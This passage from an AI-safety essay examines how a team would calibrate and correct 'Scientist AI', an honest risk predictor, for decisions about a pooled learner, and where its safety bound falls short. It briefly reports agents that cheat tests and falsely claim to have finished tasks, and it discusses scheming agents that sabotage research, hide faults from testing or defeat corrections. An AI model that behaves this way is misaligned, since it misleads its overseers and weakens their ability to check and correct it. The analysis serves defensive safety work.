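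| 37 | On the watch list | Follow it unless one person's earlier estimate falls on the other side of the threshold |
| 9, 14, 17, 26, 28 | Suspect, but the team can change course before release | Three reviewers estimate first, and the team averages the four figures |
| 23, 31 | Suspect, and only partly reversible | One of three reviewers sees the answer, and someone else checks the main claim behind it |
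| 20, 38 | Suspect and irreversible | A worrying answer can stop the decision, but a reassuring one doesn't count in its favour |

For any suspect row, if the reviewers' average and the predictor's answer fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the team should take the option that is easier to undo. In row 17, where 5% is the limit for skipping the test, suppose the reviewers average 8% and the predictor gives 3%. The team runs the test, and the average of all four figures, 6.75%, is also above the limit. If the reviewers had averaged 5.5%, the average of all four would be just under 5%, but this rule would still require the test. Under this rule, the team will occasionally run an unnecessary test.

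Nobody should decide a suspect row under a deadline of a few hours, because the pathologists relied much more on the AI when they were short of time. If the team does face such a deadline, it should again choose an option it can undo.

The strictest rule treats good and bad news differently because the mistakes have different consequences. If the predictor is too pessimistic about row 20 or 38, the team loses time investigating. If the predictor is too optimistic and the team believes it, the team can't restore the deleted copies or recall the released ones, even if it later discovers the mistake. People and agents are also least likely to check reassuring answers.

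Row 20 is easy to solve by keeping the older copies for longer. This also keeps row 31 reversible, so the team should settle row 20 first.

Row 38 is harder. The team has to show that the risk is below 1% without relying on the predictor, and its reviewers can't reliably tell 0.8% from 1.2% either. If the team can't show this, it shouldn't deploy. It could instead release the pooled learner only on computers it controls, with a tested way to shut down every copy. That would be a different decision with its own row in the register, and the team could treat it like row 31 for as long as the shutdown worked.

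## Correcting a miscalibrated region and judging how serious the failure is

Suppose the team runs 50 small experiments on pooled learners, and the predictor gives each a 10% chance of producing a fault. Faults appear in 15 of them, or 30%, so the predictor fails the calibration test in this region. It may still be reliable on the 28 familiar decisions, and the team can correct this region without discarding the predictor's other forecasts. The correction takes five steps.

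1. Stop using the region's answers for new decisions. Bengio and colleagues point out that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice only where nothing happens by default. If the predictor also screens the pooled learner's actions, the team should block those actions until it finishes the repair.
2. Pull every affected row from the register. These include rows in other regions that relied on an answer from this one. The team should also look at questions that led to no decision, such as whether to run an experiment that the predictor expected to find nothing.
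3. Correct the probabilities.
4. Retake the decisions, using the original thresholds.
5. Test the corrected probabilities on fresh questions.

### Working out the correction

An event with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and one with a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7, which are about 3.9 times as high. If the predictor makes the same mistake throughout the region, the team can multiply the odds of trouble in every answer by 3.9, which adds 1.35 to the log-odds.

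Suppose two decisions in the region each have a 10% limit on risk. The predictor gave 5% for the first, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 3.9 gives about 0.20, or a 17% chance. The same correction raises the second from 2% to about 7%. Only the first decision changes, because its corrected risk is above the limit.

Fifty experiments leave a lot of doubt about the size of the shift. Even if they are independent, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The first decision probably should change, because the 5% becomes about 10% even at the low end. At the high end, the 2% becomes about 13%. The second decision would change if the true rate were above about 38%, so the team should treat it as provisional.

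The same correction changes all four pooled-learner rows whose probabilities appeared earlier. The last column shows how far the odds of trouble would have to rise to change each decision.

| No. | Decision | Probability given | Corrected probability | Increase in odds that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Skip the test for hidden goals | 3% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 23 | Fund the filter | 88% | 66% | 1.8 times |
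| 31 | Pool overnight without review | 1.5% | 5.5% | 1.3 times |
| 38 | Deploy the pooled learner | 0.8% | 3.0% | 1.3 times |

Even at the low end of the interval, the odds rise by a factor of 2.1, so the team can make these four decisions again without knowing the exact size of the error.

### When a constant shift is wrong

A constant shift works only if the predictor errs in the same direction at every level of probability, which an overconfident predictor doesn't. Suppose events it gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, and events it gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time. The team can correct this by multiplying the log-odds of every answer by 0.39, which pulls each answer towards 50%.

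| Probability given | Constant shift | Correction for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 5% | 17% | 24% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 97% | 70% |

Both corrections fit the 50 experiments perfectly, but the second raises the 2% answer above the 10% limit. A team that has tested only answers of 10% can't tell which correction is right. It needs to test answers at several levels, especially near those its decisions depend on.

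A shift is also wrong if the region contains two kinds of question. Suppose half of the 50 experiments involved merging and had faults 50% of the time, while the rest had faults 10% of the time, as predicted. The overall rate is still 30%. But a 2% answer about merging should be corrected to about 16%, while a 2% answer about anything else needs no correction. The team should split the region and test the halves separately.

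If the predictor misunderstood the question, the team should reword it and ask again. If the predictor lacks evidence, the best correction is to supply the missing evidence. In the earlier example, the exact answer to row 17 was 6% because the data left 22% of the weight on the theory that merging spreads faults. An experiment that confirms this theory would raise the answer to nearly 20% without changing answers that don't depend on whether faults spread, whereas a constant shift would change every answer.

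With a predictor like Scientist AI, the team should keep any numerical correction outside the system, in the register or in the software that reads the answers. Under the design, developers can't adjust the predictor based on what happened after people used its answers, but Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be included as ordinary records in the data for a new training run. After retraining, the team should drop the old correction and test again. If the new version correctly gives 17% where the old one gave 5%, applying the shift again would produce 44%.

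### Why the team needs fresh questions

After the shift, the predictor's 10% answers become 30%, which matches the 15 faults in 50 experiments. The two would also match if the true rate were 20% and the team had been unlucky. The team chose the correction to fit these results, so the match is no evidence that the correction works.

Corrections also tend to be too large, for much the same reason as the optimizer's curse. Under the earlier rule, a region fails if at least 12 of 70 events with a stated chance of 10% happen. If the true rate is 15%, the region fails about 36% of the time, and in those cases the observed rate averages nearly 20%. A team that corrects only the regions that fail will therefore overcorrect on average. The second test uses fresh questions, which don't have this bias, so it may well show that the team should reduce the correction.

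The second test should concentrate on answers near the decision. To check whether a 2% answer corresponds to a true rate of about 7% rather than 15%, the team needs about 90 new questions that the predictor answers with 2%.

### Decisions the team can still undo

After the team corrects a probability, its options still depend on how much money and time the original decision used up. If the team has already spent half the money for the filter in row 23, it now has to compare finishing that filter with switching to another one a year late.

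| What the decision used up | Example | What the team can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Skipping a test before release (row 17) | Run the test |
| Time or money | Funding a filter (row 23) | Compare finishing with switching |
| The means of going back | Deleting older copies (row 20) | Stop deleting at once, before working out the correction |
| Control of the system | Deployment (row 38) | Warn users and contain what it can |
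| The ability to judge later systems | Approving a successor that helps assess the next one | Redo every assessment that used the successor's work |

The last kind of decision is the hardest to reverse. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people approve a new generation of AI agents and then have those agents help assess the next. The first assessment therefore has to cover both the risk that the new agents are scheming and the risk that people won't be able to check the agents' research well enough to judge the generation after them. A predictor that is too optimistic about new kinds of system could underestimate both risks.

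If the approval was a mistake, the team can switch the agents off, but the agents' results remain in every assessment that used them. For example, Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent-designed metric would spread to all research that tries to improve the metric. Switching the agents off also removes some of the workforce needed to redo the work.

Suppose an assessment wrongly approves an untrustworthy system 5% of the time when the previous system was trustworthy, and 90% of the time when it wasn't. The chance that the current system is untrustworthy then rises from 5% in the first generation to about 19% in the fifth. The figures are illustrative, but the risk grows whenever an untrustworthy system makes the next wrong approval more likely.

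In most sciences, researchers can correct such errors by continuing their work. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a supposed medium for light that physicists widely accepted until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon it. Physicists could safely wait for that correction, but a team that waits for later work to correct an over-optimistic safety assessment could release a dangerous system in the meantime.

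Wiblin expects AI companies to have an AI monitor itself during fully automated research and to feel reassured when it flags nothing. An honest predictor would be a better monitor, but it would also flag nothing in a region where it underestimates harm. So before approving a successor, the team should arrange to keep the older system running, label every later result with the systems that produced it, and have at least one group assess each generation without using the successor's work.

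### Is an honest error milder than sabotage?

An honest error, unlike sabotage by a misaligned research agent, stays in the same place when the team looks for it. Suppose one of 20 regions has a fault and the team can thoroughly test five regions a year. The team will find an honest error within four years, but it may never find a fault that an agent keeps out of the regions under test.

Honest errors are also easier to correct. If events that the predictor gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time this month, about the same will probably be true next month, as long as the questions are similar. A misaligned agent that learns about the correction could change its answers to defeat it.

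In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on getting an AI to report what it knows ("eliciting latent knowledge"), Bengio argues that the system he describes may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The talk's summary adds that people can trust such a system when it is highly confident. That claim is too strong for a region like pooled learners, where a predictor could sincerely give 3% to events that happen 20% of the time.

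Current agents already make errors that a disinterested predictor shouldn't make. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These results suggest that agents can give misleading reports when they can't do what people asked, though the models are older and neither result shows a hidden long-term goal.

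Honest error is milder than sabotage mainly because people can find and correct it. If the team doesn't find it before an irreversible decision, the harm can be as great. People may also check an honest predictor less carefully than an agent they distrust, which would lose part of the advantage.

### The safety bound

The theorem behind the safety case for Scientist AI limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

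chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor is *dangerous* here if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. To define R, Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how well they fit the training target, before any training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million, at any point in training.

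Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot can gradually harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000. They give this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

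Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those that fit equally well. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The bound does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also does not cover flaws in the posterior, which supplies the estimate of harm, and this exclusion matters most for a team with a bad region. Suppose the posterior implies that using the predictor raises the chance of some harm from 0.75% to 0.8%, when it actually raises it to 4%. The log-odds actually rise by 1.7, but the rise estimated from the posterior is only 0.07, so the predictor would count as safe under the theorem with a limit of 0.1.

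The full safety case also assumes that an exact posterior with its guardrail would keep total risk within the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that checking each answer separately isn't enough to establish this. For example, 40 answers that each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm would raise a 1% risk to about 7% if their effects accumulated.

### Many errors with no plan behind them

Thousands of errors can match without anyone intending it. In the chatbot example, suppose the predictor would underestimate the danger of all 10,000 messages if its data contained almost no records of slow psychological harm. If there is a 1% chance that the data have this gap, the chance of 10,000 matching errors is also about 1%.

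This doesn't refute the theorem, because a predictor that shares the posterior's mistake isn't dangerous by the theorem's definition, but a team can't use the theorem to estimate how likely such a failure is. The bound does cover mistakes the network makes in approximating the posterior. However, if one mistake in how the network generalises could cause thousands of errors, dangerous predictors might be much less rare than the chatbot example suggests. Bengio and colleagues allow for something similar when they write that the rarity can "collapse" if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training score.

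Their best reply is that an honest posterior should give the harmful theory some weight when the data don't settle whether a mechanism is harmful, and the guardrail can take that weight into account. This would have worked in row 17, where the exact answer of 6% was above the 5% limit for skipping the test. But with a 10% limit, the team would have skipped a test that had a 20% chance of finding something. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how much weight the harmful theory gets and how strict the limit is.

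Searching for approved plans makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans. Ten would work safely, 300 would work but are dangerous, and the rest wouldn't work. The guardrail approves all ten safe plans and blocks 95% of the dangerous ones, so 15 dangerous plans get through. Of the 25 approved plans that would work, 60% are dangerous.

If the 15 have something in common, such as pooling, an agent that learns from the predictor's approvals will propose more plans of that kind. People who keep revising a proposal until the predictor approves it can do the same without noticing. This can happen even if neither the predictor nor the person searching intends harm, because the search itself selects the predictor's errors and puts them together.

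The team can defend itself by limiting the number of proposals, keeping the rejected ones, and checking some of the approved ones without the predictor's help. In this example, a reliable independent check of three of the 25 working plans, chosen at random, would find at least one dangerous plan about 95% of the time.

### What the critics get right

Some objections to Scientist AI concern what people do with its answers. If someone asks how to cure a disease, a truthful answer might describe a plan that includes building a powerful agent, and anyone who followed the plan would take on the agent's risks. Scientist AI's guardrail might catch this, but only if it estimates those risks correctly.

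Another objection is that observation alone often isn't enough to learn what causes what. Suppose records show more faults in systems that merge often. Merging may cause faults, engineers may merge more often to fix faults, or large systems may have more merges and more faults. More records of the same kind may not distinguish between these explanations. The predictor can suggest an experiment for people to run, which partly answers the objection, but an agent that runs its own experiments might learn faster. The objection is strongest for new kinds of system, because few people have experimented on them.

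Wiblin also doubts Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because if it were, the leading companies would have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that competition keeps those companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods, and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He has since published it, but only a working system can settle whether Scientist AI would be more capable. If it is much less capable than the systems it has to judge, its answers about them will probably be further from the posterior. Bengio accepts that the approach may fail and defends it as one of several worth trying. That is a reasonable case for funding it, but not for relying on it alone.

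### Five reasons why errors are hard to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons people may find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research. Some of these reasons apply more strongly to a predictor than others do.

Training for human approval tends to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. This shouldn't affect a predictor trained only to match the posterior. It could affect the language models teams use today, because developers usually train them partly on people's ratings. It could also affect Scientist AI indirectly, if people searched for plans that would pass both the predictor and the reviewers.

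AI systems, including predictors, can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Held-out questions provide some protection. If events the predictor gave a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the team can see that something is wrong without understanding the mistake.

AI agents' errors are also more correlated than people's. This concern applies most strongly to a single predictor, because its answers all come from one network, one prior and one dataset, while ten agents might at least try different methods.

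The amount of AI research makes it harder to see how results depend on each other and pressures reviewers to work quickly. A team with 40 decisions in its register can avoid these problems, but a team whose agents ask the predictor thousands of questions for a single safety report probably can't, unless it works out which few answers the conclusion depends on.

Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments. Scientist AI's Explainer would state its reasons in ordinary language, although Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. When a question resolves, the team can score the answer without following the argument. The team can't score the answer to row 38 before deployment, so it would have to judge the argument, which could look sound but rest on the same flaw in the data as the answer.
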